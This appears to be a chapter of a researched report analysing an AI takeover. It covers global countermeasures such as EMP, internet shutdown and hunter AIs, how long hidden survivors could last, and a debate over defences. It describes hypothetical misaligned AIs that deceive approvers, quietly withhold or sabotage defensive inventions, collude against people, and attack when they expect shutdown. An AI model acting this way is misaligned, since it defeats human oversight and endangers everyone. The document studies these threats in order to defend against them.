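The RAND participants wanted to counterattack once they knew about the rogue AI, but weren't sure how. Vermeer (2025) examined three possible methods in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. He assumed the AI had spread around the world and was about to cause a catastrophe. He considered only methods that might work globally and that the United States might be able to use quickly on its own.

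One is to explode nuclear warheads high above the Earth. Each explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse, which causes sudden high voltages in wires and can destroy the electronics attached to them. In principle, a single country could use such pulses to wreck the computers and power grids that an AI runs on. It would need a lot of warheads, however. By Vermeer's estimate, one explosion produces a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would require

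15,000,000 / 100,000 = 150 explosions.

Nobody knows how much damage even a strong pulse would do to a data centre. Ordinary building materials weaken it, and a windowless building with metal walls reduces the field inside to about a tenth. Long power lines are much more exposed, so the pulse might spare the AI's processors while blacking out the cities around them. The attack would also look like the start of a nuclear war to other nuclear powers, which might fire back. Vermeer thinks a worldwide attack of this kind may be extremely unlikely to meet all the conditions for success.

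A government could also try to shut down the internet, so that the AI could not copy itself to new computers or coordinate the copies it already had. Vermeer describes three ways to do this, and each has a serious weakness:

- The companies that run the internet's main networks could stop directing traffic. The United States would have to control nearly all of them at the same moment, and most are probably based abroad.
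- The operators of the domain name system, which translates the names of websites into numerical addresses, could switch off its central servers. Nine of the twelve operators have their headquarters in the United States. Most lookups would probably fail after about a day, but an AI could simply use the numbers.
- Workers could disconnect undersea cables and the buildings where networks exchange traffic. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest of these buildings and some key cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Satellites and private networks would still carry some of it, and there are more than 1,000 such buildings and over 600 active or planned cables.

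A shutdown would badly disrupt banking, emergency services, industry and the armed forces, and it would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from every computer it had reached, and organise this without the internet.

Vermeer's remaining option is to send other AI programs after the rogue one. His colleague Edward Geist came up with the idea of *digital vermin*, which would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. A *hunter/killer AI* would find the rogue AI's copies and delete them. The hunter might have an important advantage, because its makers could give it entire data centres to run on, while the rogue AI might have to steal computing power from scattered devices.

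Such programs should do less damage to infrastructure than a pulse or a shutdown, but people might lose control of them too. The limits that keep a hunter under control could make it too weak to win. A built-in off-switch would help people get rid of the vermin afterwards, but the rogue AI might find the switch first. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two methods, though still highly speculative. The difficulty is greater against a superintelligence than he describes. A program that could outwit one would presumably have to be almost as capable itself, and people would have to trust it just after trusting another AI had turned out to be a mistake.

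Vermeer suggests combining the methods, with the pulse as a last resort, but the methods could interfere with one another. Cutting the internet would also stop a hunter from following the rogue AI to new computers, and a pulse might destroy the data centres that gave the hunter its advantage. People would have to choose the order carefully when they might barely be able to communicate.

### When a response hurts people more than the AI

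One of Vermeer's conditions for using a pulse applies to any destructive response. It must reduce the AI's ability to achieve its goals by more than it reduces people's ability to fight back and survive. Imagine that the two sides are equally strong, and that a strike destroys 60 percent of the AI's capacity and 80 percent of humanity's. The AI has lost more than half of its strength, but it is now twice as strong as its opponents:

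(1 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.8) = 0.4 / 0.2 = 2

The outcome then depends on which side recovers faster. Vermeer mentions that an AI might have shielded robots or restore itself from backups. People would need electricity, communications and computers to repair those same systems. They would also have more urgent problems, because without power many water pumps stop, hospitals rely on whatever generator fuel they have, and shops can't keep food cold. The engineers and soldiers needed for the next stage of the response would be trying to feed their families. Many people might survive such a blackout for a long time, but organised resistance could collapse within weeks.

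The strongest argument for a destructive response is that an AI needs electricity more urgently than people do. People lived without it for almost all of their history, though in far smaller numbers than today's eight billion. A computer without grid power stops as soon as its backup power runs out. If the AI still depended on the public grid, a blackout might disable it almost completely.

Stopping an AI doesn't destroy it, however. Any copy still on a disk could start running again when the power came back. To make the blackout worthwhile, people would have to find and destroy the copies, or guard the computers, while the power was off. If they failed, they might have lost much of their own strength and only paused the AI.

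A destructive response would therefore work best early, while the AI had no power stations or factories of its own. But this is also when people would be least sure they were under attack, and least willing to wreck their economies on a suspicion. By the time everyone was convinced, the AI might have its own power supply, and a blackout would hurt only people. Much of the value of fast detection is that it makes drastic measures unnecessary.

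Local measures avoid much of this damage. Vermeer left them out of his comparison because they don't reach the whole world, but he expects that authorities who know where the AI is would do better to cut the power to a group of data centres or a region. OpenAI's response in July was even more limited. On 19 July it began to stop the tests in which the agents were running, and it later isolated the files that make up the model mainly responsible. It could do this without asking anyone because it owned the computers. Stopping the tests and isolating the files would have achieved much less if the agents had been running on thousands of strangers' machines.

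### One command or many

A response might come from one central authority or from many separate ones, and the Spanish conquests show the dangers of each. Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa on the first day they met. The empire relied so heavily on his orders that it did little to resist while he was a prisoner. The Mapuche had no emperor, so Spain couldn't defeat them by capturing one ruler. In Mexico, though, Cortés was able to find allies because the local peoples were divided.

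A central authority can act quickly once it knows what is happening, stop different parts of a country from working against one another, and negotiate with other governments. But it has to wait for news to reach its leaders, and an AI that deceived or killed a few of them might stop everyone waiting for their orders from acting.

Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, adds a more general reason to worry about tightly connected systems, drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow's work on industrial accidents. When the parts of a complex system depend closely on one another and there is little time to spare, an error may spread before operators understand it. Jackson recommends building resilience among individuals, companies, and local, state and national governments, as countries have done for civil defence and counterterrorism. He mostly considers accidents well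 short of a global catastrophe, so his proposals might do less against an enemy that deliberately looks for weaknesses.

The value of many separate defenders depends heavily on what counts as success. Take ten groups, each with the 41 percent chance of completing all four steps from the start of this section, and assume that they succeed or fail independently. The chance that at least one group succeeds is

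1 − 0.59^10 ≈ 0.995, or 99.5 percent.

If the aim is to keep resistance alive somewhere, this is excellent. But if the AI can recover from any place where it survives, all ten groups have to succeed, and the chance of that is

0.41^10 ≈ 0.0001, or about 1 in 7,500.

Dispersed institutions would make it harder for either side to win completely, so the contest would probably last longer. The internet would have the same effect because it has no central point of failure. Engineers designed it that way so that communication would survive damage, but an AI that had spread across it would benefit too.

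Groups acting independently can also do harm. If ten governments could each launch a nuclear pulse, and each had a 5 percent chance of doing so by mistake, the chance of at least one mistaken launch would be about 40 percent. It therefore makes sense to let many people take safe steps, such as disconnecting a local power station's control system from the internet, but to require wide agreement for steps that could harm everyone.

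Vermeer similarly thinks governments should coordinate and plan with their partners before a crisis, so that local, regional and national authorities can all respond quickly. This would combine some of the unity of a central command with the safety of having many defenders. Governments would also avoid having to negotiate during an attack, when an AI could interfere.

Each new British prime minister writes orders by hand telling the commanders of the country's nuclear submarines what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Governments could give the operators of power grids and data centres similar instructions for an AI attack, to follow if they lose contact with the capital. But governments would have to decide beforehand what evidence of an attack was good enough, and an AI that learned the criteria could avoid leaving that evidence, or fake it to make operators shut down their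 own power stations.

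## How long scattered survivors could hold out

Suppose an AI's opening attack kills 99.99 percent of humanity and leaves 800,000 survivors, the number in Vermeer's pathogen example. The survivors have no working governments or armies and can do the AI very little harm, so holding out means staying alive. How long they last depends on whether they can feed themselves and raise children, how hard the AI looks for them, and what its industry does to the planet.

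### What survivors would need

Food would be plentiful at first. An adult who ate nothing but grain would need roughly 250 kilograms a year, so 800,000 people would eat about 200,000 tonnes a year. The world usually stores several hundred million tonnes. Much of it would spoil, but the rest could still feed the survivors for years. Fetching the grain would be more dangerous than running out of it, because an AI could put a camera on every large silo.

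People who grow their own food can avoid those trips, but gardens are visible from the air. In 1936 a Russian family, the Lykovs, fled religious persecution and settled deep in the Siberian forest. They lived there for 42 years without outside contact, though the mother starved after frost destroyed their crops. In 1978 a helicopter crew noticed their garden by chance while looking for somewhere to land a team of geologists.

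Water is easier to find, but people have to stay near rivers, lakes or wells to get it. Boiling it takes a fire, which a heat-sensing camera can detect at night.

A group of survivors also has to be large enough to keep having children for many generations. In a very small group, relatives soon have to marry each other and inherited diseases become more common. In 1980 the geneticist Ian Franklin proposed, as a rule of thumb, that a population needs about 50 breeding members to avoid serious inbreeding in the short run and about 500 to preserve genetic variety in the long run. His numbers are for a population in which everyone is equally likely to have children, so a real population usually has to be several times larger. Lochran Traill and colleagues reviewed estimates for 212 species in 2007 and found a median minimum viable population of about 4,200.

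Humans might manage with fewer, because they can plan who has children with whom. Frédéric Marin and Camille Beluffi simulated a centuries-long space voyage in 2018 and found that 98 people could be enough if they followed strict rules about breeding. Smaller groups have also grown without any plan. In 1790 fewer than thirty people, mutineers from the *Bounty* and Tahitians, settled on Pitcairn Island. Ten years later only one of the men was alive, mostly because they had killed one another, yet by 1856 the island had nearly 200 inhabitants. They had a fertile island to themselves and, later, visits from passing ships.

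Inbreeding therefore probably wouldn't doom a hidden village of a few hundred people, at least for several generations, but a fire, an epidemic or two bad harvests might. A family of five is much harder to find than a village of 500, but its children eventually have to look for partners outside the family. None of the four Lykov children ever had children of their own.

### Refuges from disasters

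Many researchers who have studied where people might survive a global catastrophe favour islands. The New Zealand researchers Boyd and Wilson looked for islands that could still feed their populations if soot from a nuclear war blocked much of the sunlight. The Jerusalem Post lists New Zealand, Australia, the Solomon Islands, Iceland and Vanuatu among the likely places for survivors. Boyd and Wilson's earlier paper, *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats*, combined 14 indices to rate islands from 0 to 1 as refuges from a catastrophic pandemic. Australia came first with 0.71, followed by New Zealand with 0.64 and Iceland with 0.58.

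Even these islands have weaknesses. According to *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*, New Zealand doesn't currently grow enough frost-resistant crops to feed all its citizens after a nuclear war. The shortage would matter much less if a disease had already killed most of the population. Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026), in *No Place to Hide?*, reviewed 152 documents on disasters including nuclear war, volcanic eruptions, pandemics and long blackouts, and found no place that could withstand every type of disaster. Australia did best, but it would still need trade with other countries.

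People could also eat in a world with little sunlight, given enough preparation. David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce's 2014 book *Feeding Everyone No Matter What* proposes foods such as mushrooms grown on dead trees and bacteria fed on natural gas. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* combined similar low-cost foods into balanced diets and found no life-threatening deficiencies. But the diets depend on a rapid increase in production, through steps such as converting paper mills to make sugar, which people hiding in a forest couldn't do.

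All of these studies are about disasters that don't look for people. An AI might, which would turn some of a good refuge's advantages into disadvantages. The rankings are public, so the best refuges are obvious places to search. The sea that protects an island from infection also makes it hard for the inhabitants to escape. Jehn and colleagues count a large industrial base as a strength, since a country can convert its factories to make food. But working factories would also make the country a possible rival to an AI, which would probably attack it early.

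An underground shelter would be harder to spot. Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes*, recommend refuges that don't depend on the surface and discuss how their occupants could produce food and deal with waste. An AI could still find such a shelter from the heat it has to release, or from the plans and invoices its builders left behind. A submarine can move, but its crew usually has to come back for food after about three months. *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (2018) cites earlier authors who concluded that most catastrophes are either too small for refuges to matter or too large for them to help. A superintelligence determined to find survivors could well be a catastrophe of the second kind.

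### How long a search would take

A simple model shows what matters most in such a search. Imagine that the AI finds and kills half of the remaining survivors in each period, and that each person's chance is independent of everyone else's. After *n* periods, the expected number of survivors is

800,000 × (1/2)^*n*

The expected number of survivors is about 780 after ten periods and drops below one after 20. The search therefore takes about 20 months if a period is a month, and about 20 years if it is a year. The exact end is uncertain because it depends on how long the last few people happen to avoid being found. The chance that nobody is left is 47 percent after 20 periods and 95 percent after 24.

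Most people would die long before the end, and half would be dead after one period. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting exercise, defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors, and the population in the model falls below that number in the eighth period. So a person could still be hiding in the twentieth period, more than ten periods after humanity had lost any realistic chance of recovery.

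The halving rate is invented, and so are the changes in this table.

| Change to the example | Periods until the expected number of survivors is below one |
|---|---|
| No change | 20 |
| The attack leaves ten times as many people | 23 |
| The population grows by 3 percent a year, and each period is a year | 21 |
| People live in 8,000 groups of 100, and the AI finds whole groups at once | 13 |
| One percent of people hide so well that the AI finds only a tenth of them in each period | 86 |

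The number of survivors has little effect on how long they could hold out. Saving another 7.2 million people from the opening attack would buy only three more periods, because the AI would find most of them early on. The length of a period matters much more, and it depends largely on the AI's equipment. A drone that flew at 100 kilometres an hour and watched a strip one kilometre wide would cover 2,400 square kilometres a day. With 2,000 such drones flying around the clock, the AI could search all the world's land in about a month. If it found half of the people still hiding on each pass, the search would take less than two years.

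Births would help only against a very slow search. A population growing by 3 percent a year doubles in about 23 years, so it could replace its losses only if the AI took at least that long to find half of it. Few populations have ever grown that fast, and none did so while in hiding.

Living in groups shortens the search even if a group is no easier to find than a single person. In practice a group would be easier to find, because a hundred people leave paths, smoke and rubbish. A captured group might also know where others were. The groups in the table have 100 people each, barely enough to keep reproducing even on the most hopeful estimate above. Groups of 1,000 would be more viable, but there would be only 800 of them, and the AI would find the last one after about ten periods.

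Good hiding places make by far the biggest difference. In the last row of the table, the AI kills more than 96 percent of the survivors in the first five periods, but mostly those who were easy to find. By the tenth period, nearly four fifths of those left are good at hiding, and the search slows. A family deep in a mine might escape the hundredth drone for the same reason it escaped the first. But an AI could learn from each camp it found and move its machines from empty regions to difficult ones, so the share of well-hidden people it finds in each period might rise above a tenth.

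### Guerrilla wars

Guerrillas often hide from a much stronger enemy for years. Ben Connable and Martin Libicki studied 89 insurgencies for RAND's *How Insurgencies End* (2010). The median insurgency lasted ten years, and 17 lasted at least twenty. The government won 28, the insurgents won 26, 19 had a mixed result, and 16 were still going on.

Weaker sides have also won more often over time. In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguin-Toft examined 200 conflicts since 1800 in which one side was far more powerful, measured by population and armed forces. The stronger side won 71.5 percent overall, but its win rate fell from 88.2 percent before 1850 to 48.8 percent in the second half of the twentieth century.

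The way the weaker side won makes these numbers less encouraging. According to the French Ministry of Defence's summary of the book (2013), the stronger side usually has less at stake and is likely to withdraw if the war becomes too long and expensive. An earlier article by Arreguín-Toft (2001), with the same title, compares this to the boxing match in which Muhammad Ali let George Foreman punch himself into exhaustion and then knocked him out.

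The communists won in Vietnam in 1975, even though defections from their side had risen from about 18,000 to more than 40,000 in the year after the Tet Offensive of 1968. American support for the war was collapsing at the time, and American troops soon began to leave. Fidel Castro had perhaps 300 full-time fighters in the summer of 1958, against a Cuban army of 30,000 to 40,000. He won within months because the army's soldiers deserted or changed sides.

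An AI might have no voters to lose and no soldiers who could desert. It would suffer only material losses, and losing a few drones might not matter to it. It could still decide that the last survivors weren't worth pursuing, but they would then survive only because it was indifferent to them, a much weaker position than Castro's.

Arreguín-Toft's explanation also suggests that survivors would do badly. He thinks the outcome depends on how the two sides' strategies match. The strong side won 76.8 percent of conflicts in which both sides took the same approach, but only 36.4 percent of those in which the approaches were opposite, as when a strong army fights a conventional war against guerrillas. He puts systematic violence against civilians in the same category as guerrilla warfare, because both avoid the enemy's army and attack its will or ability to fight. An AI trying to kill everyone would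 be using such violence, so its approach would match that of survivors fighting as guerrillas. The 36.4 percent figure is fairly uncertain because it comes from only 22 conflicts.

Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson explain the trend differently in *Rage Against the Machines* (2009), which uses data on 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005. They argue that modern armies rely on vehicles, so their soldiers spend less time among local people, learn less from them, and struggle to tell guerrillas from everyone else. An AI's forces would be entirely mechanical, but survivors wouldn't gain the same advantage if the AI wanted everybody dead, because it wouldn't need to tell guerrillas from farmers.

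Guerrillas also rarely survive alone. In Connable and Libicki's cases, insurgents with a state sponsor won about two decided conflicts for every one they lost, while those without a sponsor won three and lost 18. Insurgents with a safe area to retreat to won almost half of their decided conflicts, compared with about one in seven for those who had none. The Greek communists, for example, kept escaping into Yugoslavia until Tito closed the border in July 1949, and were defeated soon afterwards. After an attack on all of humanity, survivors would have no friendly country to retreat to, only places such as caves and forests.

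The median of ten years is weak evidence of how long people could survive an attempt to exterminate them. It leaves out movements that governments crushed at the start. Most guerrillas in defeated movements also didn't fight to the death, because they could surrender or go home. They usually had a large civilian population around them to supply food and recruits throughout the war.

### The last goats and rats

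Conservationists who remove invasive animals from islands face a problem closer to the AI's, because they fail if even a few animals survive. Between 2001 and 2006, hunters killed more than 79,000 goats on Santiago Island in the Galápagos. The campaign cost about $6.1 million, of which $2 million went on the last 1,000 goats. That is about $53 for each of the earlier goats and $2,000 for each of the last 1,000. The team then spent nearly $500,000 more checking that none were left.

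The hunters put radio collars on some goats, called *Judas goats*, and let them go. Goats like company, so the collared ones led the hunters to hidden herds. An AI could track a human survivor who was looking for other people in the same way, and the survivor might never know.

A single animal can be very hard to catch. In 2004, researchers in New Zealand released one rat with a radio collar on a rat-free island of about ten hectares and then tried to recapture it. It evaded them for ten weeks, swam 400 metres to another island, and stayed free for another eight weeks.

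An extermination can also fail if it leaves even a few survivors. In 2011 conservationists dropped poison on Henderson Island in the South Pacific and killed almost all of its tens of thousands of rats. Genetic tests later suggested that 60 to 80 had survived, and from these the population recovered. Rats can have several litters a year, whereas a human group of the same size would need generations to recover, which would give the AI time to try again.

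People are much better than goats at understanding what is hunting them. They can stop lighting fires, move at night and stay away from strangers. But a superintelligence might understand people better than any hunter understands goats, and it would have much more than $6 million to spend. The rising cost of the last few kills is a good reason to expect a long search, but a weaker reason to expect it to fail, because conservationists with small budgets have often succeeded.

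An eradication campaign cleared rats from South Georgia, an island in the South Atlantic, without anyone having to find each one. Helicopters spread hundreds of tonnes of poisoned bait across more than 1,000 square kilometres, wherever rats might live, and the South Georgia Heritage Trust declared the island free of rodents in 2018. An attacker that can make the whole habitat deadly doesn't need to know where the survivors are hiding.

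### When there is nowhere left to live

An AI might destroy the survivors' habitat without meaning to kill them. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, an article on AISafety.info, accepts that an AI might ignore people in remote places as long as they didn't start rebuilding civilisation. But the AI's industry could keep growing until it covered the Earth with machinery, overheated it, or captured all the sun's energy. Humans have treated other species in much the same way. Loggers, for example, can wipe out a forest bird without trying to kill it. According to *Extinction of the human species*, infectious disease contributed to only 3.7 percent of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008, while habitat destruction is a major cause of the present loss of wildlife.

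A rough calculation shows how fast this could happen. People currently use energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts, and nearly all of it ends up as heat. The Earth absorbs about 6,000 times as much from the sun. If an AI's industry started at humanity's present level and doubled its energy use every year, it would match the absorbed sunlight after

log₂(6,000) ≈ 12.6 years.

The Earth would then have to radiate twice as much heat as it does now. Radiated heat rises with the fourth power of temperature, measured from absolute zero, so the average surface temperature would rise from 288 kelvin (15°C) to about

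288 × 2^(1/4) ≈ 342 kelvin, or 69°C.

Three years earlier, the average temperature would already be about nine degrees higher than today, enough to ruin farming in much of the world. The calculation ignores changes in clouds, ice and water vapour, and assumes an energy source such as nuclear fusion or sunlight collected in space. Solar panels on the ground would take up land but add much less heat, because they mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway.

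Nobody knows whether an AI's industry could double every year. After an attack that wrecked the human economy, it would probably start from a lower level, and each halving of that level would add a year before the planet became too hot to live on. But if the industry did grow at that rate, its heat would make the planet uninhabitable several years before a search that found half the remaining survivors each year had found them all. Better hiding would not help, since the heat would reach people in caves and submarines too. A sealed shelter with its own cooling might last longer, but only until the machinery failed or the AI wanted the land.

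Survivors would have much more time if the AI built most of its industry in space and left the Earth alone, as long as it still let enough sunlight through. An AI that surrounded the sun with solar collectors could freeze the planet, killing survivors without having to look for them.

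## Which side grows stronger with time

People hiding in forests gain little from delay if the AI's industry keeps growing. Earlier in a contest, or before it starts, people would still have governments, factories and perhaps AI systems of their own. They might improve their defences faster than the AI improved its means of attack, and delay would then help them.

### Two growth rates

Suppose that an AI's power to attack, *A*, and people's power to defend themselves, *D*, both grow exponentially, and that an attack succeeds once *A* exceeds *D*. If attack grows at a rate *a* and defence at a rate *d*, then after a time *t*

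*A*/*D* = (*A*₀/*D*₀) × e^((*a* − *d*)*t*)

where *A*₀ and *D*₀ are the starting values. The ratio rises if *a* is larger than *d* and falls if it is smaller.

Suppose people start out eight times stronger than the AI. If the AI's power doubles every year and people's doubles every two years, people's lead halves every two years, and the AI catches up in six. If the growth rates are swapped, people are 64 times stronger after six years. In the first case, starting 16 times stronger would delay the AI's catching up by only two years, so a small difference in growth rates can matter more than a large head start.

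Nobody can measure either kind of power this precisely, but the example is useful because most of the disagreement about delay is over how large *d* would be and who would control the things that make it grow.

### The case for defence

Vitalik Buterin objects that *AI 2027* in effect sets *d* close to zero. In its scenario, the leading AI gains enormous industrial and destructive power while everyone else's abilities stay roughly the same, even though there are cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI could cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest could install some sensors, lamps and filters in buildings.

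He begins with disease. Ventilation, filters and germ-killing ultraviolet lamps would clean the air. Continuous testing would tell people within hours that they were infected, and would also pick up new viruses, which PCR tests can't do because they look for genetic sequences that scientists already know. Better treatments would strengthen the immune system in general, and local factories could make them. He guesses that cleaner air would cut the spread of airborne disease fourfold, early quarantine threefold, and even a crude boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together that makes

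4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

which fits his overall estimate of a 10- to 20-fold reduction.

An outbreak dies out if each infected person infects fewer than one other. Measles, one of the most contagious diseases, typically spreads from one person to between 12 and 18 others if nobody is immune. An 18-fold reduction in transmission would cut a starting value of 15 to about 0.83, but a tenfold reduction would leave it at 1.5. Buterin's measures would therefore stop measles among people without immunity only near the top of his range, though he expects them to stop every airborne disease that exists today.

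An AI could also design a disease to defeat one of the three measures. If the tests missed its virus, people wouldn't know to quarantine, and the other two measures would reduce transmission only sixfold. Each person with a virus as contagious as measles would then infect 2.5 others on average. So Buterin's measures look much stronger against natural epidemics than against an enemy that knows what they are.

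Some of his other ideas are openly science fiction, such as filters inside the nose and a wearable device that prints and injects a treatment for each new infection. He admits his biological defences don't cover killer drones the size of mosquitoes, or *mirror life* (organisms made from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules, which an immune system might not recognise). He doubts either could produce a sudden and complete victory.

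Buterin is also more optimistic about computer security than most experts. He accepts that attackers would find plenty of bugs if only they had a superhuman bug-finder, but he argues that developers with the same tool can find the bugs before they release their software, or prove mathematically that the code does what it should. He shows a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines of well-secured code, though the numbers come from a survey by an AI research tool. Some bugs would remain in unimportant software and in cases where people can't specify exactly what they want, but he thinks neither exception applies to the systems that keep people alive. Equipment already in place may be a bigger problem, since power stations and hospitals often keep the same machines for decades.

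The RAND researchers Vermeer and Heitzenrater similarly argue in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* that a superintelligence would still face limits from computation, information theory and physics. A 256-bit encryption key, for example, has about 10^77 possible values, too many for any machine to try. Unless the encryption had a flaw, it would be easier to trick someone into revealing the key. Operators can make that harder by requiring several people to approve each use. If an AI had an independent 50 percent chance of deceiving each of five approvers, it would have about a 3 percent chance of deceiving all five, though one forged order might fool them all. Disconnecting a computer from the internet doesn't fully protect it either. Stuxnet, malicious software that researchers discovered in 2010, got into isolated computers at an Iranian uranium plant, probably on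 USB sticks.

Buterin wants people to have AIs on their own devices that are loyal to them and warn them about manipulation. A Taiwanese app already scans messages on the user's phone for suspicious links and rumours. A slightly weaker AI might be enough to protect someone from a stronger one, because pointing out a trick can be easier than inventing it. Buterin doesn't expect everyone to have such an AI in time, but thinks it might be enough to equip the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the important decisions.

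Buterin sets three preconditions for these defences to protect more than a few hobbyists:

- Local authorities, whether human or AI, run the world's physical security, and the leading AI doesn't control all of them.
- The leading AI can't immediately hack and disable the defences of every country or city.
- The leading AI doesn't control the flow of information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

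He thinks the first is uncertain. Governments might all buy their security systems from one large company, or they might choose local and open-source ones.

### Why a partial failure might be enough

These defences could be useful even if people couldn't win. Buterin argues that a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that was already powerful from attacking.

Suppose such an AI values its present position at 80, total victory at 100 and the aftermath of a failed attack at 20. If *p* is its chance of success, attacking is worthwhile only if

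100*p* + 20(1 − *p*) > 80, or *p* > 0.75

A 30 percent chance of failure would therefore be enough to deter the AI from attacking, even though it would probably win a war. But if the AI expects people to shut it down soon, it might value its present position at only 30, and would then attack with any chance of success above 12.5 percent. Partial defences are much less of a deterrent to an AI that expects to be shut down, and they don't deter one that wrongly thinks it can't fail.

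### Who would build the defences

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2025) reposts Buterin's essay on LessWrong and answers it point by point. He agrees that a rival company with a friendly superintelligence could foil any particular attack, including one with biological weapons, but he doubts that such a rival would exist. He imagines the leading companies buying, joining or crushing their competitors in 2028, so that misaligned AIs and their offshoots develop nearly all the new technology. Those AIs would build the wearable injectors, and would sabotage them if it suited their plans. He sees the same problem with the loyal AI on everyone's phone, because in the "race" ending nobody learns in time how to make a powerful AI loyal to anyone.

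Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, argued similarly in the same discussion that if one defence stood in the way of a takeover, the AIs could supply a poor version of it or fail to invent it. Hundreds of AI companies might not help, because they would all train their systems with similar methods and data.

Demski also objected to Buterin taking biology, hacking and persuasion one at a time, because a misaligned superintelligence would probably choose a method better than any people can list. Like the Existential Risk Observatory's objection to RAND, this argument can't show that the unlisted method exists. It is also weaker against broad defences. Clean air would help against any airborne germ, including one nobody had thought of, and a town that makes its own electricity is harder to black out by any means.

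Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, asked whether the AIs could withhold defensive inventions without being detected. He suggested a test in which a company asks its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and separately asks human experts for 50 of their own. If the experts have an excellent idea that the AI left out, the company has some evidence that the AI is withholding ideas, and it can train the AI to stop.

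Kokotajlo thinks the AIs could easily get around Davidson's test by generously funding all kinds of defensive projects and neglecting only those that would actually stop them. People would then argue about whether the gaps were suspicious. He compares this to corporate governance at OpenAI. Outside experts could list reforms to prevent its leaders from gaining too much power, and OpenAI probably isn't carrying out the best ones, but there is no consensus that this proves bad intentions. Lukas Finnveden, another participant, replied that a company has much more control over its AI than a few charities have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo accepted that things would be different if the whole company distrusted its AI. The test therefore seems most useful to people who are already suspicious, and in *AI 2027* most of the people in charge are not.

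Yudkowsky, who hadn't yet read Buterin's essay, gave a more general reason for pessimism. He asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of delusions they had developed in conversations with chatbots. He added that even after Covid-19, governments hadn't shut down gain-of-function research (experiments that can make pathogens more dangerous), let alone invested heavily in defences before the next disaster.

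In the 1990s, companies and governments spent several hundred billion dollars correcting software that could not handle dates after 1999, and they finished most of the work before the deadline. But they knew exactly when the problem would strike, and they had no opponent trying to stop them. Defences against a hidden AI would have no known deadline, and many of the people who would have to pay for them don't believe in the threat.

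### Surviving the first strike and winning the war

Kokotajlo agrees that Buterin's three preconditions might be enough to prevent a total victory in one strike, but he doesn't think they would stop the AI from winning the war. France could have a power grid that no superintelligence could hack and still lose to an army of robots and drones built in the United States and China. Buterin's measures mostly keep people alive, but people would also need some way to destroy the other side's factories.

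Several armed forces run by different AIs might provide one. Finnveden thinks Buterin's first precondition is partly meant to achieve this, but worries that all the AIs might be misaligned and cooperate against people. Davidson answered that an AI might do better by exposing the others in return for a reward. People could make such an offer more believable through courts and contracts, whereas AIs plotting a takeover would rely on promises from partners who were already breaking the law. Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, thought any such deal would be worthless because people couldn't check or enforce it. Whether a deal would work depends partly on how greedy the AIs are. An AI content with a modest fortune would be much easier to recruit than one that wanted most of the stars.

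Despite their disagreement, Kokotajlo and Buterin both think that it would be dangerous to build one dominant AI and hope it is aligned, and that a longer development period would leave more room for defensive technology. Kokotajlo also expects real events to be messier than the clean strike in *AI 2027*, which he says he and his coauthors were under pressure to keep short and simple. He could imagine "something more like a messy war", but he still thinks people would probably lose, because the AI would be more skilled and also start from a stronger position.

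### Six months behind

Even a friendly AI might arrive too late to help. Kokotajlo fears that defenders six months behind a misaligned superintelligence would lose, because it might sabotage their countermeasures or think of a strategy they had missed. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader. But he expects the extra work of making an AI trustworthy to delay a company by more than three months.

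Davidson thinks a six-month lag would be fine. He expects both the building of large-scale physical infrastructure and an AI takeover to take years, so the defenders would have time to catch up on most of what they needed.

The growth example makes this easier to compare. If the follower repeats the leader's progress after a delay *L*, and power doubles every *T*, the leader is always ahead by a factor of

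2^(*L*/*T*)

A follower six months behind has about a third of the leader's power if power doubles every four months, and about 70 percent if it doubles every year. So Davidson is probably right if factories and robots decide the contest, and Kokotajlo is probably right if the quality of each side's plans decides it. A cleverer AI could also turn its lead in software into an industrial lead by disabling the follower's factories.

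### How fast AI is improving

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do it. In January, METR (2026) calculated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time on the original chart at four months.

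METR's new version, published in November 2026, added much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Newsroom America, some abilities are still growing exponentially, but the models do worse at tasks that require judgment than at programming. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

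The growth rate appears to be more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blog post by ErnestScribbler (2026), reanalyses METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend could still be biased if the human testers on the harder tasks were more skilled, and METR's published data can't show whether they were.

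AI progress looks less dramatic in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that METR's chart and *AI 2027* greatly overestimate the length of task AI can handle in real research, and that the gap is growing. He relies mainly on data from OpenAI and Google. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that from March to October 2026, agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Results varied a lot by type of work, with agents succeeding 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

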